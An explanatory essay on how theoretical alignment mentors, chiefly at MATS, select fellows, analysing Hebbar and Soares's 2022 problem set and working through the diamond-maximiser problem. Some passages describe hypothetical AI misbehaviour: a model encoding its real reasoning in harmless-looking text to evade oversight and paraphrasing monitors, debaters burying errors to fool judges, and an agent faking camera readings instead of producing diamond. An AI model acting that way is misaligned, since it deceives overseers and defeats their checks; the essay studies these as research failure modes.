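# Work tests and selection problems set by mentors of theoretical alignment fellowships

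## What theory mentors ask of applicants, and why

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. Many alignment researchers run experiments on existing models. A smaller group works with definitions, arguments and proofs, and some of them mentor junior colleagues for a few months at a time. Each of these mentors has a handful of places at most and far more applicants. Choosing applicants is hard because the value of theoretical work may not be clear for years, and most applicants have done little of it. Many mentors have therefore written their own tests, made up of open questions, mathematics problems and small pieces of research, which applicants do at home and the mentor reads.

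The best-documented of these tests come from MATS, a fellowship that began at Stanford as SERI MATS (SERI is the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative). MATS once stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, but its *Frequently asked questions* now expand the name as Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security. Fellows, formerly called scholars, work full time for ten to twelve weeks in Berkeley or London and can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. MATS planned its summer 2026 cohort, the largest up to then, for 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The fellowship is divided into streams, each with its own research agenda and run by a mentor or team who selects the fellows for it. MATS compares applying to streams to applying to PhD supervisors.

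Some of the theory streams work on agent foundations, which is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents, goals and trust are. One stream studies when a reasoner that learns from data and has limited computing power should come to trust another such reasoner. Agent foundations is a kind of conceptual research, the wider term for alignment research that advances by argument, definition and proof with little experimental feedback. Another stream on MATS's theory track uses "conceptual" for tasks that are hard to verify and have no clear ground truth, but on which argument can still make progress. The essay *Agent foundations* (2025) contrasts the field with science and mathematics. A scientific theory is judged by whether it predicts new observations, while a theorem needs only to follow from its axioms, whether or not they describe anything real. Neither check helps much with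 work on trust between reasoners, because a theorem can be valid but concern the wrong notion of trust, and experiments on today's models will seldom show which notion is right.

Mentors lose research time when they choose a fellow poorly. Drew, Kidd and Vaughan (2024) reported in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that 95% of surveyed mentors expected an additional fellow to slow progress on their own projects. MATS concluded that it would "rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant". Its second reason for difficult applications is that it believes most of the programme's impact will come from a few exceptional people, so a test needs questions hard enough to separate very good applicants from good ones.

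These two reasons fit together less well than MATS suggests. If most of the value lies in a few people, rejecting one of them is the more serious mistake, and a programme should be slow to prefer it. The preference makes sense only if hard questions identify the best applicants, and MATS accepted in the same passage that they also discourage some promising people from applying. Hard questions also let in some people they should have kept out. In *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) reported 461 applicants and 69 acceptances. Acceptance rates ranged from 0 to 31% between mentors, and one mentor took no one because they found no applicant good enough. Rocket, Gil and colleagues still expected that some fellows who reached the main research phase would never achieve enough to justify the mentoring, and thought that a better application could have identified them.

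### Why the usual evidence says little

Mentors can compare applicants for experimental work in fairly ordinary ways. In the first half of 2024, MATS staff interviewed 31 senior people in AI safety, and yams, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, sorted researchers by their strengths. "Iterators" are strong empiricists. If two Iterators have spent equal time in academia, the one with more papers of the same quality is better, and if they have the same score on a coding test, the faster one is better. "Connectors" are strong conceptual thinkers. Yams and colleagues had no such rule for comparing them and called them extremely difficult to identify in advance. A few interviewees would have trusted measures of general intelligence, or even coding scores, but the most widely supported method was to have several experts talk with the candidate, usually over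 weeks.

The coding test came from CodeSignal, a company MATS hired to assess general programming ability. In the winter of 2023-24, 40% of accepted fellows had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants. MATS bought the test only for its empirical streams, presumably because a proof about trust doesn't depend on writing correct code under time pressure. A mentor can learn somewhat more from machine-learning papers, since they show that an applicant can finish a project. But a person can publish several of them without ever having to decide what a word like "agent" should mean.

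The report's interviews need careful reading because they record opinions, and because most of the Connectors the report names, including Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger, can design experiments as well as argue. Pure theorists are probably even harder to spot because they have fewer intermediate results to show, though nobody in the report measured this. One interviewee also thought selection questions were the wrong tool, and argued that MATS should interview everyone who passed a first screen because interviews would take less time and judge applicants better. Whether interviews take less time depends on the numbers. Interviewing sixty applicants for half an hour each takes thirty hours of a mentor's time, while reading sixty written answers at ten minutes each takes ten. A written question also gives applicants days to think, which is closer to how theorists work.

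### How MATS has chosen its fellows

In 2022, applications to MATS consisted mostly of answers to questions set by mentors. For that summer's cohort, MATS asked each mentor for questions good enough to identify people the mentor would be happy to supervise. The call for the following winter, *SERI MATS Program*, listed 17 mentors, including the theorists John Wentworth, Nate Soares and Vanessa Kosoy. Applicants sent a CV and written answers to the selection questions for each stream they wanted to join. The questions were public on the programme's website. MATS called them "potentially hard" and advised that one strong application might be worth more than several moderate ones. Applicants had a month to apply, and decisions were scheduled for nine days after the deadline.

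In summer 2023, decisions were still based mainly on answers to mentors' questions and prior research experience, according to *SERI MATS Summer 2023 Cohort*. By that winter, the questions were part of a general application form, which showed a mentor's questions only to people who had selected that mentor. In 2024, MATS split the process into two stages. Its *Program Overview* for that summer describes a first form, after which successful applicants chose mentors and received those mentors' "selection problems", some of which took about ten hours. The summer 2025 application followed the same order.

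*My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant's account of the 2024 round, shows how much practice had come to vary. Of the first 18 mentors available, ten asked questions that called for anything from a few sentences to several hundred words. The applicant answered 13 mentors and got interviews with three of them. One of the applicant's five offers came from a mentor whose questions the applicant had skipped for lack of time, so written answers had clearly become optional for some mentors. However, the applicant had a strong record in experimental work, which makes the account better evidence about empirical streams than about theory.

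Through the summer of 2025, each stream read its own applications. According to MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, review became partly central with the next cohort, in the winter of 2025-26, and fully central in the summer of 2026. About 2,200 people applied that summer (MATS, 2026). A language model screened out those who clearly fell short and graded the remaining applicants' materials against rubrics. The mentors in each stream then ranked the people who got through, and MATS made about 120 offers.

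Theorists have kept more of the older arrangement than empirical researchers have. In the application for the winter 2027 cohort, MATS gives every applicant a 20-minute reasoning test. Empirical applicants then take one or two standard assessments of technical skill and research taste (judgment about which questions and next steps are worth pursuing). Theory applicants instead go directly to the streams, which set their own questions. Most of these are short, though a stream may ask for a research proposal. Mentors can also add interviews and work tests (tasks that resemble the research itself). For the theory track, MATS also looks for formal work that applicants have already written.

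### Five kinds of task

The tasks that mentors have set over these years fall into five kinds:

1. An open research question has no agreed answer, and the applicant writes down whatever progress they can make.
2. A critique takes a published proposal and asks where it fails.
3. A distillation is a shorter and clearer account of a difficult text.
4. A mathematics problem asks for a proof, a calculation or a formal definition.
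5. A small research project takes several hours of actual research and ends in a write-up.

Vivek Hebbar and Nate Soares's 2022 problem set belongs with the open questions. The post *Consider trying Vivek Hebbar's alignment exercises* quotes them describing the problems as "basically research questions". Rocket and colleagues quote a shorter example from 2023: "Is 'Bayesian expected utility maximizer' a 'True Name' for a generally powerful intelligence?" Such a maximizer assigns probabilities, updates them on evidence and picks the action with the best average result by its own scale of value. A "True Name" is alignment jargon for a definition that captures an idea so exactly that it still holds when something powerful optimises against it. An applicant can defend a "yes" from a textbook, so a mentor probably learns more from whether the applicant notices that no physical agent could compute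 all those averages, and from what they would put in the maximizer's place.

Even a very short question can help a mentor tell which applicants have worked in an area. David "davidad" Dalrymple asked applicants for their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system (one that involves chance and combines smooth change with jumps between separate states) and why they preferred it. Applicants who have never worked with such systems won't have a favourite definition.

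*My SERI MATS Application* gives a complete example of a critique question. In it, a successful 2022 applicant published their answers, including several on Eliciting Latent Knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. Training may produce a "human simulator", which predicts what a human observer would believe, instead of the intended "direct translator", which reports what the AI's own model of the world contains. The two give the same answers wherever humans can check. Applicants had to explain why penalising any model that resembles a known human simulator does not work.

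The applicant considered similarity in answers and similarity in weights separately. If the penalty is on similar answers, a model can predict what the known simulators would say and answer differently somewhere while still simulating a human. If the penalty is on similar weights, a large network can compute the same function with many different settings, so distance between weights is weak evidence that two models compute different functions. The applicant then asked the mentor to say if this was wrong. A reader can check an answer like this step by step, which is much harder to do with an essay on True Names.

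The same application contains a problem halfway between mathematics and philosophy. Given two sets of images, such as huskies and lions, and some classifiers that tell them apart, the applicant had to define a new classifier that also separates the sets but uses "different features", without being given a list of features. The main difficulty is choosing the definition. In another part, the applicant had to give a loss function (the quantity that training reduces) that would produce such a classifier. Each part had a limit of about 500 words, and the mentor warned that there might be no canonical solution.

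The applicant wrote all this in a single pass. In a note added to another answer for publication, the applicant concedes that one argument was a stretch and blames the deadline. MATS accepted the applicant anyway. The mentor who read that answer may not have minded or noticed, or may not have been the one who made the offer.

Neel Nanda, whose stream studies the internal workings of neural networks, asked applicants to do a small research project, making about ten hours' progress on an open problem.

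### Measuring whether a test works

A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no tendency either way. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* gives a correlation of 0.03 between applicants' ranks on a 2026 test of research taste and their ranks on the composite score used to screen empirical applicants, so an applicant's rank on one was almost no help in predicting their rank on the other.

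Reliability is how closely a score would match one from another grader or an equivalent question. If two mentors mark the same essays and their marks correlate at 0.5, the reliability of one mentor's marks is 0.5, and about half of the variation in those marks comes from something other than the essays' quality.

Validity is how well a score predicts what it is meant to predict, and researchers usually give it as a correlation. A test whose scores correlate at 0.4 with the quality of fellows' research two years later has a validity of 0.4 and accounts for 16% (0.4 squared) of the variance in that quality.

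Reliability sets a ceiling on validity. In the standard theory of tests,

validity ≤ √(reliability of the test × reliability of the outcome measure).

If the question and the outcome measure each have a reliability of 0.5, the question's validity cannot exceed 0.5, even if it tests exactly the right ability. Outcomes are hard to measure reliably in theoretical work. MATS called the definition of good alignment research "very complicated" in *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*, and two experts who disagree about what good work is will also disagree about which fellows went on to do it.

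The last term, AUC (area under the curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen selected applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. MATS found an AUC of 0.634 for the research-taste test when it compared applicants whom at least one stream had ranked (placed on its list of people it would take) with those whom no stream had ranked. This AUC measures agreement with the mentors' choices, so if mentors chose badly, a test that matched those choices would still have an AUC close to 1, though its validity could be nil.

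A single mentor is unlikely to find out which is the case. Suppose a mentor takes three fellows in each of two cohorts a year. After three years, the fellows' application scores correlate at 0.3 with how well they did. With 18 people, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation is about −0.2 to about 0.7, so the test could be useless or excellent. Pooling results from many streams would narrow the range, but theory mentors each ask different questions.

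## Hebbar and Soares's problem set of 2022

When statistics can't determine whether a test works, the next best thing is to read its questions and consider what could have produced a good answer to each. The problems that Vivek Hebbar and Nate Soares set in October 2022 are well suited to this because the whole set is public and two people later posted answers.

Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *Our Team* names him as the primary author of most of its agent foundations agenda. Hebbar had just started a small research team at MIRI, with Soares as a part-time mentor. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), two forum users question Thomas Kwa, one of the team's first members, about how it fared, and other members join in.

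The MATS stream dealt with "consequentialist cognition", meaning thought that picks actions for their expected results. Successful applicants began with six weeks of online training at 10 to 20 hours a week. According to *SERI MATS Program*, only some of them would go on to two months of full-time research in Berkeley, so mentors could assess them again after reading their answers. MATS's *Winter 2023* lists 58 fellows and 17 mentors in the whole cohort.

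### The rules

Every applicant had to attempt either Problem 2 or the three main parts of Problem 1. Hebbar and Soares advised people to concentrate on one or two hard questions and leave the others blank. They gave word counts for typical good answers but told applicants not to bother shortening longer ones. For Problem 2, they also wanted applicants to describe every difficulty they noticed and every idea that failed, and to explain why it failed. They didn't mind if this was roughly written.

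On 18 October, six days before the deadline, the mentors added that anyone who used deep learning in Problem 2 must specify the setup and explain why the system would generalise as claimed. A file conversion had scrambled the numbering on the programme's announcement, and one reader had to ask which problems were compulsory.

Asking for failed ideas is probably the best feature of these rules. A mentor can see from a list of abandoned schemes whether the applicant dropped each one for a good reason, which a finished essay wouldn't show. But letting applicants choose their problems makes them harder to compare. If one criticises a proposal and another designs a diamond maximiser, the mentor has no common scale for judging them. Long, unpolished answers also take longer to read, and a tired reader may mistake length for thought.

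### Problem 1: criticising a proposal

For Problem 1, applicants picked an alignment proposal and a specific task for the AI, such as guarding a diamond in a vault with cameras and motion sensors. They described the training process in as much concrete detail as they could. Then they turned to the "doom list", the mentors' name for a numbered list of arguments by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) to kill everyone.

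Applicants chose two or three of the arguments. In about 250 words for each, they explained what the argument meant for their proposal and whether it was valid. If it was, they spelled out what would go wrong in training. They also looked for flaws in the argument and for setups it would not apply to. For one argument, they suggested a repair in about 200 words and judged whether it would work. The compulsory parts came to between 700 and 950 words, plus the description of training. In an optional part, applicants could give a verdict on the whole proposal and name the broadest class of proposals that the same flaws ruled out.

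Two answers about debate, one of the proposals on the mentors' list of examples, can differ widely. Debate could be used, for example, to review changes to a bank's software for security holes. Two copies of one model read the same change, and one argues that it is safe while the other argues that it has a hole. After ten messages, a programmer picks the winner, and training makes messages like the winner's more likely. The hope is that true claims are easier to defend than false ones, so that the programmer reaches the right verdict even on code too complex to review alone. Argument 20 on Yudkowsky's list concerns the systematic errors of human raters, which a model can learn to exploit.

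A weak critique might argue that human judges have biases, that a clever debater will learn to exploit them instead of telling the truth, and that debate cannot produce an aligned AI because nobody can remove these biases. Each step is plausible, but the same argument could be made against any other method that relies on human ratings. The critique also leaves out the second debater, who gains by exposing the first one's tricks.

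A strong critique starts with that second debater. Suppose the defender gives a fifty-step argument that no attacker can reach the customer database, and one step is false. If the opponent can point to the false step, the judge has to check only that step, and even a biased judge may get it right. So the doom argument holds only if there is a falsehood that the opponent can't expose. Long arguments can contain one, because the opponent may have good reason to think the conclusion is false (the code resembles code that attackers have broken before) without knowing which of the fifty steps fails. Training then rewards defenders for burying errors in long arguments if the judge accepts any argument that the opponent hasn't refuted, but it punishes honest defenders of code that is safe for complicated reasons if the judge distrusts long arguments.

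The same analysis suggests a repair. The applicant could propose that the opponent wins only by producing a working attack, since an opponent who has found a real hole can write an attack that uses it, and the judge can run that attack. Biases then matter much less, because the judge watches a program run and has little to weigh up. However, a win for the defender now shows only that one copy of the model failed to produce an attack in the time allowed. The repair also doesn't extend to tasks where nobody can demonstrate a failure by running something, such as judging whether a research plan is safe. An applicant who points out these limits has answered the mentors' follow-up question of whether more brainstorming along the same lines would work or would meet a fundamental obstacle.

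A mentor can learn more from the strong version because particular parts of it can be wrong. It shows that the applicant can trace an abstract worry through a training process to a definite failure. But in 2022 people who worked on debate already knew about errors hidden in long arguments, so an applicant who had followed their work could have written the critique from memory. A mentor could check for this in an interview by changing the setup (say, by letting the judge ask each debater one question) and seeing whether the applicant can redo the analysis.

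### A published answer to Problem 1

Mikhail Samin posted part of an answer to Problem 1 in November 2022. Samin chose externalised reasoning oversight, in which a language model reasons in written English and overseers check it for signs of deception. The task was to produce a solution to the Eliciting Latent Knowledge problem that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano would find no fault with.

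The better half of the answer deals with argument 27, that selecting for thoughts that look good also selects for thoughts that reveal less. Samin explained how this would happen under the proposal. Training rewards correct answers and reasoning that human raters like, and slightly penalises extra steps, so the model gains by packing its real working into sentences that look harmless. Overseers might have a second model paraphrase the reasoning to break any code that depends on particular words, but Samin argued that the first model would then learn to store its working in meanings that survive the paraphrase. This argument is specific to the proposal, and a reader can dispute each step.

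Samin was vaguer about argument 22, that an AI's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment. Samin answered that "multiple loops" in the training favour more agentic behaviour and that nothing pushes towards alignment. A commenter asked what this would correspond to inside the AI and offered a counterexample, in which a model already cares somewhat about keeping people alive and training rewards it for plans that get a character in a story safely away from a mugger. More of this training could both improve the model's planning and extend its concern for people to new situations. If such a training run is reasonable, argument 22 does not hold for every training run. Samin replied that people need concrete stories when they expect a process to succeed, not when they expect it to fail.

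Samin has a point that anyone who wants to train a dangerous system owes other people a reason to expect it to be safe. But this is a much weaker defence of an application answer, because the mentors had asked for as much detail as possible about what would go wrong. Without that detail, a grader can't tell an applicant who has worked out a failure from one who has learned that failure is the expected answer.

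### Agreement with the mentors

Samin wrote the answer for Soares and Hebbar, and later explained that some of its claims lacked a full justification because those two readers would understand the intuitions behind them. This was sensible, but it also shows how a question can unintentionally reward agreement, because a grader who accepts the conclusion fills in gaps that one who rejects it would notice.

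Hebbar and Soares gave applicants some room to disagree. They asked for flaws in both the proposal and each doom argument, and for Problem 4 they offered replies by Yudkowsky's critics. But an applicant could fill in the section on flaws without much conviction. For argument 22, Samin wrote in that section that no setup had come to mind that would both avoid the failure and be useful, then added two tentative suggestions. Nobody outside the stream knows how the mentors would have marked a well-argued case that Yudkowsky was wrong.

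Comparing the two mentors' marks would not have revealed the problem. They would have needed a grader who disagreed with them. Suppose each mark is the sum of the answer's quality and its agreement with the mentors' views, that these two parts are independent and have equal variance, and that Hebbar and Soares hold the same views. Their marks would then match perfectly, giving a reliability of 1, but each mark would correlate with quality at only 1/√2, or about 0.71.

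Such graders are hard to find in a small field. A contest on two other alignment problems named Soares, John Wentworth, Richard Ngo and Lauro Langosco as its judges. A critic objected that the four seemed to have one first-author paper at a top machine-learning conference between them, and the organisers answered that few other researchers had thought substantially about these problems. Both were probably right, and a mentor who wants an outside opinion on an agent foundations answer has the same difficulty finding someone qualified.

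A mentor might also have good reasons to want people who share their outlook. Peter Barnett, another early member of Hebbar's team, told Bird Concept and colleagues that the team often lost months on work that Soares did not consider promising. Kwa thought that anyone in a similar position should start with a better understanding of Soares's worldview and of how it can fail. Kwa's advice is a reason to select people who understand the mentor's view, even if they don't accept it. A mentor can test for understanding separately from agreement by asking applicants to state the best case for a position they reject.

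Selecting for agreement itself is riskier. Kwa said that Soares became visibly distressed when he thought someone was mistaken, and that this conditioned the team to voice less disagreement. Kwa also noted that Soares later supplied important context. An outside researcher eventually pointed out so many problems with the team's work that Kwa would have left sooner if someone had raised them earlier. People chosen because they agreed with Soares would have been even less likely to find those problems.

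Applicants had more reason to hold back than full members of a team did. MATS knew that fellows were sometimes reluctant to be open with the people who judged them. That same winter it gave fellows, but not applicants, support staff who took no part in evaluation. According to *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*, this was partly to resolve issues that fellows would not take to their mentors.

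### Diamonds, distillation and a published dispute

In Problem 2, applicants had to describe a scheme for using a computer with unlimited speed and memory to produce an AGI that maximises the amount of diamond in the universe. Hebbar and Soares said it was largely a test of the ability to think concretely, and they wanted detailed pseudocode because verbal descriptions often hide the hard part. Agreeing with the mentors probably helps less here than in Problem 1, since an applicant has to build something before anyone can find fault with it. Extra time and background reading both help, as others had already written about diamond maximisers.

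For Problem 3, applicants read between 10 and 100 pages on one research agenda. They then wrote one summary of its main idea and another of what must be true of the world for the idea to work, each in at most 100 words, and also summarized the key points. The mentors set the problem largely to find good distillers, though they also expected to learn something about researchers.

The second summary is more revealing. An applicant who picks the report on Eliciting Latent Knowledge can write the first by condensing its introduction, but for the second they have to work out that many of its suggestions depend on some measurable property, such as simplicity or speed of computation, to separate the direct translator from the human simulator. Authors don't always list such assumptions in one place, so an applicant who has only skimmed the text will probably miss some.

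A mentor who knows the source can grade a two-hundred-word distillation in a few minutes, and a misreading is easier to show than a lack of originality. The applicant, however, may have spent a whole day on the reading. Someone who already knew the agenda could skip most of the reading, and someone who found a good summary online could skip nearly all of it, so a mentor who wants a fair comparison should set a text that is new to everyone.

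Distilling well also takes practice. In the third week of their training, fellows in Wentworth's stream distilled a mathematical topic slightly beyond their grasp, according to *Content and takeaways from SERI MATS training program*. A clumsy summary may therefore reflect a lack of training that the fellowship could have provided. *My suggestions on beginner steps in AI alignment* recommends explaining ideas simply to check whether one understands them. It also advises beginners to write up their own ideas before they try distillation, because bad distillations are themselves a danger.

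Hebbar's team would have benefited from someone good at distillation. Kwa had hoped the project would produce a clear published account of Soares's views, which Kwa thought Soares communicated badly. But a distillation alone did not satisfy the compulsory part of the application, so even a gifted explainer had to attempt one of the first two problems.

For Problem 4, applicants read Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano's response or the response from DeepMind's alignment team, and analysed one point they had thoughts about. The mentors set no word count. They could learn something from the choice of point, since an applicant with good judgment will pick one that the rest of the dispute depends on. This is the easiest of the four problems to answer from earlier reading, because the dispute was public and many forum users had already commented on it. Agreement with the mentors could also count most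 here, as an applicant might simply defend Yudkowsky's side on a point that the mentors had long considered settled.

### Wasil's case and Ngo's exercises

Akash Wasil thought more people should try the problems, including those who had no plans to apply, and reposted them on the day applications closed. Wasil was impressed by how well the problems directed people to the core problems of alignment, encouraged them to come up with their own ideas and helped them notice and articulate their confusions, while still providing a fair amount of structure. A member of Hebbar's team who had helped with the exercises, and admitted to being "naturally a fan", asked for more reasons to do them, writing that without these most people couldn't decide to do them over Ngo's exercises or the questions of other MATS mentors. Nobody replied under the post.

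Ngo's *Alignment research exercises* is a list of a few dozen tasks for people who have taken an introductory course in AI safety. He rated each task's difficulty from one to three stars but warned that he had not tried to solve them all. Some of the tasks test standard knowledge of machine learning, and others are open research questions. He wanted problems that can be stated clearly and that lead into "interesting depths".

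One of the easier problems comes from game theory. A thousand people each own a left shoe, 1,001 people each own a right shoe, and a pair sells for $10. The task is to find the core, meaning every way of sharing the money that no group could improve on by trading only among themselves. Together the owners can earn $10,000, and they can still earn that if any one right-shoe owner leaves, so in the core each right-shoe owner gets nothing. Any left-shoe owner can make $10 with one of them, so each left-shoe owner must get at least $10. That uses up the whole $10,000, so the only division in the core gives each left-shoe owner $10 and each right-shoe owner nothing.

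This exercise is good to do alone because people can find their own mistakes, but it is a poor selection question because applicants can look up the method. Hebbar and Soares's problems are nearly the reverse. A mentor can learn a good deal from an answer to Problem 1, but a learner working alone gets no sign of whether their answer is any good. Ngo raised a similar concern when a reader suggested an exercise on investigating the neurons of a new kind of network. He replied that it was too broad for people to know where to start or how much progress they were making.

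Model answers are of limited help for conceptual tasks. Ngo asked people to explain why cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a scheme in which an AI infers a person's goals while working alongside them, does not solve alignment. One reader followed the link to the provided answer, could not see how it was relevant, and wrote a different answer.

Wasil's best point is about confusion. In Problem 2, applicants had to record every difficulty they noticed and imagine how their own scheme had failed, which few of Ngo's exercises require. But Wasil was describing what people gain from doing the problems, and problems that provide those benefits could still fail to identify who would make a good fellow.

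### Prizes

MIRI offered prizes for the answers, "likely on the order of $5000" for excellent ones, and the mentors expected good answers to be valuable research. MIRI does not seem to have announced any winners, so it is not known whether it paid anyone, or for which answers.

Two similar contests did publish their results. Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* covers 30 proposals from 25 people on Eliciting Latent Knowledge. The center awarded a total of $70,000 to eight of them and promised to release summaries of the proposals with counterexamples. The other contest, for which Soares was named as a judge, drew 118 submissions. Its organisers gave seven prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and five honorary mentions of $1,000. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* includes the judges' comments on the seven winning entries.

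Hebbar and Soares published no marking scheme, so a list of winners for the 2022 problem set would have been useful mainly for its examples. Later applicants would have learned more about the standard from one prize-winning answer with a paragraph of comments than from the instructions. They would also have learned whether an answer that rejected the mentors' views could win.

### What became of the team

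Hebbar's team took on James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen from MATS around January 2023. Both had presumably attempted the problems, as applicants to the stream had to. But the mentors may already have known Larsen, who had spent the previous summer in Wentworth's stream. Jeremy Gillen joined later through a project with Larsen.

The research went badly by most members' accounts. Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" by the output. Gillen called the project a failure by the standard of solving any part of alignment, but reported learning more in those six months than at any other time. Barnett was also disappointed, but could now "put on my Nate-hat" and see why a given proposal would fail, which is almost exactly the skill Problem 1 called for. Hebbar was still somewhat excited about a direction begun in June. Kwa attributed the poor results to the team's inexperience, Soares's unusual methods and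 trouble communicating with him, so the selection questions may have had little to do with them.

Kwa divided the work into two steps. A researcher first finds two conflicting intuitions, one that something is possible and one that it is not, and then uses philosophy, mathematics and computer science to resolve the conflict. Kwa felt fairly competent at the second step but never learned the first. In Problem 1 the mentors did the first step for applicants by supplying both a proposal that might work and an argument that it could not. An applicant could therefore do very well on the problem and still get stuck on the first step in the actual work, as Kwa did.

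Problem 2 resembles the job more closely. Gillen described building a simple model of an agent that could improve its beliefs without changing what its goal meant. Barnett noticed that this agent could not plan to gather evidence. When they tried to fix that, the agent had to model its own future planning, which led to more patches and faults. Applicants working on the diamond maximiser likewise proposed a scheme, found out how it failed and tried again. Hebbar and Soares would probably have learned more by making Problem 2 compulsory, though they might have received fewer applications.

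Larsen continued this work at MIRI, then left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation. He is now a researcher at the AI Futures Project, according to MATS's *Thomas Larsen*. Whether his career counts in favour of the problem set depends on whether the mentors wanted theorists or people who would be useful to AI safety in other ways.

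## The diamond question worked through

Hebbar and Soares's Problem 2 asked for a diamond-maximising AGI built with an unlimited computer. Yudkowsky (2015) had posed this as an open problem seven years earlier, in *Diamond maximizer*. Most of the difficulties below were therefore in print before anyone applied, so a mentor cannot assume that an applicant who mentions them thought of them independently.

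### What the two relaxations remove

With unlimited computing power, an applicant can write "try every plan" without explaining how a machine would search them all. Faster hardware would not solve any difficulty that remains.

The question uses diamond in place of human values because nobody can write down what makes a future good. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky defines diamond as carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. The score of a history of the universe is the total time that such atoms spend bonded this way.

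The definition is slightly too broad. It also counts one carbon atom in each molecule of neopentane, a hydrocarbon gas, because that atom is bonded to four other carbon atoms. But that is only one in five of neopentane's carbon atoms, compared with nearly all of those in a large diamond, so a maximiser has no reason to make neopentane. Mistakes like this don't matter as long as only diamond gets the highest score.

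Yudkowsky also described an easier version, in which the computer is outside the physics of the universe and meets no other agents like itself. Hebbar and Soares did not say which version they meant. One applicant, who later posted an expanded answer to Problem 2, noted that some schemes depend on whether the computer is a physical object and whether people may use it more than once.

### Predicting and choosing

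An answer can begin with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which predicts with a weighted mixture of all programs that match every observation so far. Each program has a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits. The probability of a given next observation is the share of the total weight that belongs to programs predicting it.

Suppose a sensor has produced 01010101. A 10-bit program prints 01 forever, and a 25-bit program prints 01 a thousand times and then only 1s. Both fit, but the shorter one has 2^15, or 32,768, times the weight. A string x gets a probability of roughly 2^−K(x), where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints it. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Marcus Hutter called this a universal solution to all passive prediction problems, though an incomputable one.

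"Passive" means that the predictions do not affect what happens next. To cover action as well, Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, combined Solomonoff's mixture with decision theory. The resulting agent, which he called AIXI in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), receives an observation and a numerical reward at each step and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. In pseudocode:

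```
repeat at every time step:
    for each policy:
        score = 0
        for each program that reproduces the history so far:
            score = score + 2^(-length of program) * VALUE(program, history, policy)
    carry out the next action of the policy with the highest score
    add that action and the new observation to the history
```

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. In AIXI, VALUE is the sum of the rewards that the program predicts, up to some final step, if the agent follows the policy.

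In the inner loop, some programs run forever without printing the next observation, and no general method can identify all of them, however fast the computer. An applicant can get round this by allowing only programs of at most *l* bits and stopping each one after *t* steps. There are fewer than 2^(*l*+1) such programs, so a fast enough computer will finish. But the agent then cannot represent a world whose shortest description is longer than *l* bits or takes more than *t* steps to run.

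The remaining step is to rewrite VALUE so that it returns an amount of diamond. A prose answer can cover this step in half a sentence ("and then pick the plan that leads to the most diamond"), and a reader may not notice that anything is missing.

### Rewarding a sensor

The easiest VALUE to write uses a camera. Every program in the mixture predicts the camera's data, so VALUE can run an image classifier on the predicted frames and count the diamonds in them. The agent will then put pictures of diamonds in front of the lens. In *Ontology identification*, a companion article, Yudkowsky imagined the agent building a second machine to seize its webcam and show it pictures. Adding scales or an X-ray machine changes what the agent has to fake, but faking the readings is still much easier than turning planets into diamond.

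De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, objected to reward signals in general because an agent's builders care about changes in the environment, and any signal is only a proxy for those changes. De Blanc wanted to write the goal directly in terms of the environment.

### Finding diamond inside a program

VALUE must therefore look inside the programs. Suppose the program with the most weight simulates the Earth down to the last atom. The scheme selected it because its output matched the camera, which doesn't determine how it stores an atom. One program might keep a list of atoms and their positions, another might store quantum fields, and a third might reach the right predictions by a calculation in which nothing corresponds to an atom. Yudkowsky called this difficulty ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of things that a model treats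 as existing.

An applicant might respond by fixing the format. Suppose the mixture contains only simulated universes of classical atoms. Each atom is stored as a type number (6 for carbon) with a list of the atoms bonded to it, and the agent knows which simulated light reaches its camera. VALUE then needs only one line:

```
count the atoms of type 6 whose list of bonded atoms is exactly [6, 6, 6, 6]
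```

Yudkowsky worked out what such an agent would conclude in the real universe, which is not made of classical atoms. Quantum experiments would rule out every straightforward hypothesis in the mixture. The simplest remaining hypothesis would be a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the camera. The agent would try to increase the diamond in that imagined outer universe, and it isn't clear what it would do in ours. An applicant today could start from quantum fields instead, but that works only if physics has no deeper level.

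A better repair would be a rule that translates a goal from an old ontology to a new one. De Blanc tested one on a very small case. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program looked for two probabilistic maps, one from the new cells to the old and one back, such that each model predicted the other's movements and observations as closely as possible. In the best of ten runs, the map from new cells to old matched the ends with the ends and split the middle cell almost equally between the two old inner cells. The translated goal had the desired values, 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else.

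De Blanc called the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. An applicant with an infinite computer can ignore the slowness, but the method has another problem, which doesn't show up with the corridor's original goal. If the goal had been to stand in the third of the four cells, De Blanc's map would give the five new cells the values 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0. The middle cell would be worth about half as much as the fourth, although nobody decided that it should be.

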